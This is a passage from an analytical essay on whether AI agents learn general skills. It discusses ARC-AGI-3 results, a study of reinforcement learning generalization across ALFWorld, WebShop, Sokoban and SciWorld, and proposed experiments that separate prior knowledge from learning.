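Prior knowledge is harder to separate from learning. The designers tried to limit the games to basic concepts that all people share, such as objects. But a model that has read about thousands of games may recognize a lock, a patrol or a sliding block after a few moves. That would be task identification on a large scale, with game mechanics in place of training tasks. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. It may learn faster than people do, or it may know more kinds of game. Both explanations also fit ARC Prize's observation that a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game's mechanics.

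The timing allows a third explanation, that the public games served as a guide for reinforcement learning on similar ones. Models available when ARC-AGI-3 appeared scored under 1%, and the high scores came from models released months later. There is no direct evidence that such training happened. Marcus (2026) complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that little is known about how the system works, and wrote that the key question is how robustly it can build models of new environments. Broad skill at static puzzles doesn't seem to be enough for a high score on ARC-AGI-3. On the ARC Prize results page, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have similar scores on the older ARC-AGI-2, where the agent infers a rule from examples (81.7% and 83.9%), but very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 (2.6% and 72.4%). Some of that gap may come from different harnesses.

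Astra also provides some of the best evidence so far of general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote new tools for each game, including search algorithms and planners. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for predicting patrols. A system that infers a goal and then writes a planner for it is retargetable over a fairly broad range of goals. However, people invented the search algorithms, and Astra could have learned them from its training text. The search also ran partly in external programs, so we can't tell from this whether the network itself contains an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define one. The range of goals is also limited, since ARC Prize points out that the games have no randomness and that their goals are fixed.

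### Reinforcement learning on one domain

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that training a language model by reinforcement learning in one environment did not strengthen it everywhere, although such an improvement might be expected if broad training had given the model a general way of learning to act. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, some practice on examples, then trained separate copies by reinforcement learning, each in one of four text environments. The table shows the percentage of tasks each copy solved. Bold marks the environment it trained in.

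| Trained in | Household (ALFWorld) | Shopping (WebShop) | Box puzzle (Sokoban) | Laboratory (SciWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Household | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Shopping | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Box puzzle | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| Laboratory | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Every copy improved on the kind of task it was trained on and got worse on all the others, even when the tasks looked similar. Household and laboratory tasks both involve fetching and manipulating objects, yet training on household tasks nearly halved success in the laboratory, a larger drop than training on the abstract box puzzle caused.

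Liu and colleagues suggest that training environments preserve more of a model's other abilities if they require long plans and give the agent a lot of text to sort through. They tested the second idea by adding irrelevant details, such as the color of a wall, to the training descriptions. This usually reduced the loss of other abilities, but only one of 15 comparisons showed a copy of the model finishing above its starting point in an environment it had not trained in. They describe their evidence on what makes a good training environment as indicative, since they used only four environments.

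This result counts against the hope that more training of any kind will produce generality. But each copy trained in a single environment, so the result doesn't directly test the argument for variety. The model was also small, and Liu and colleagues measured success on a single attempt, not how quickly an agent improves over several.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could extend that experiment by training copies of one model in 1, 4, 16 and 64 environments, with the same total amount of training, and testing every copy in environments built by other people. If variety produces a general learner, the losses should turn into gains at some point as the number of environments grows, and the gains should extend to environments unlike any used in training. If variety only widens coverage, gains should appear only in environments similar to one used in training. Without a fixed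 total, any gain might come from the extra computing, as with DiscoRL's second version.

For agents like AdA, the most useful change would be to withhold a whole type of goal or rule from training, instead of particular combinations. For example, an agent might train only on goals that require bringing objects together, then be tested on keeping them apart. Success would show that it can pursue a type of goal its training never rewarded. The experimenter could also increase the variety of the other goals to see whether the agent does better on the withheld type.

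The difficulty in testing language models is making their prior knowledge useless. One could build pairs of games with the same underlying structure, one with familiar mechanics and one with those mechanics reversed, so that keys lock doors and touching the exit loses points. People would play both versions too. If a model needs far more extra actions on the reversed game than people do, it was relying on what it already knew about games. If it keeps its advantage over people on the reversed game, learning is the better explanation. Changing the winning condition halfway through a game would test whether the model can drop a goal it has already inferred.

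Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release another test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are already finished, so their scores on the day of release can't come from practice on similar tasks inspired by the benchmark. In March 2026, the models then available failed the same release-day test on ARC-AGI-3.
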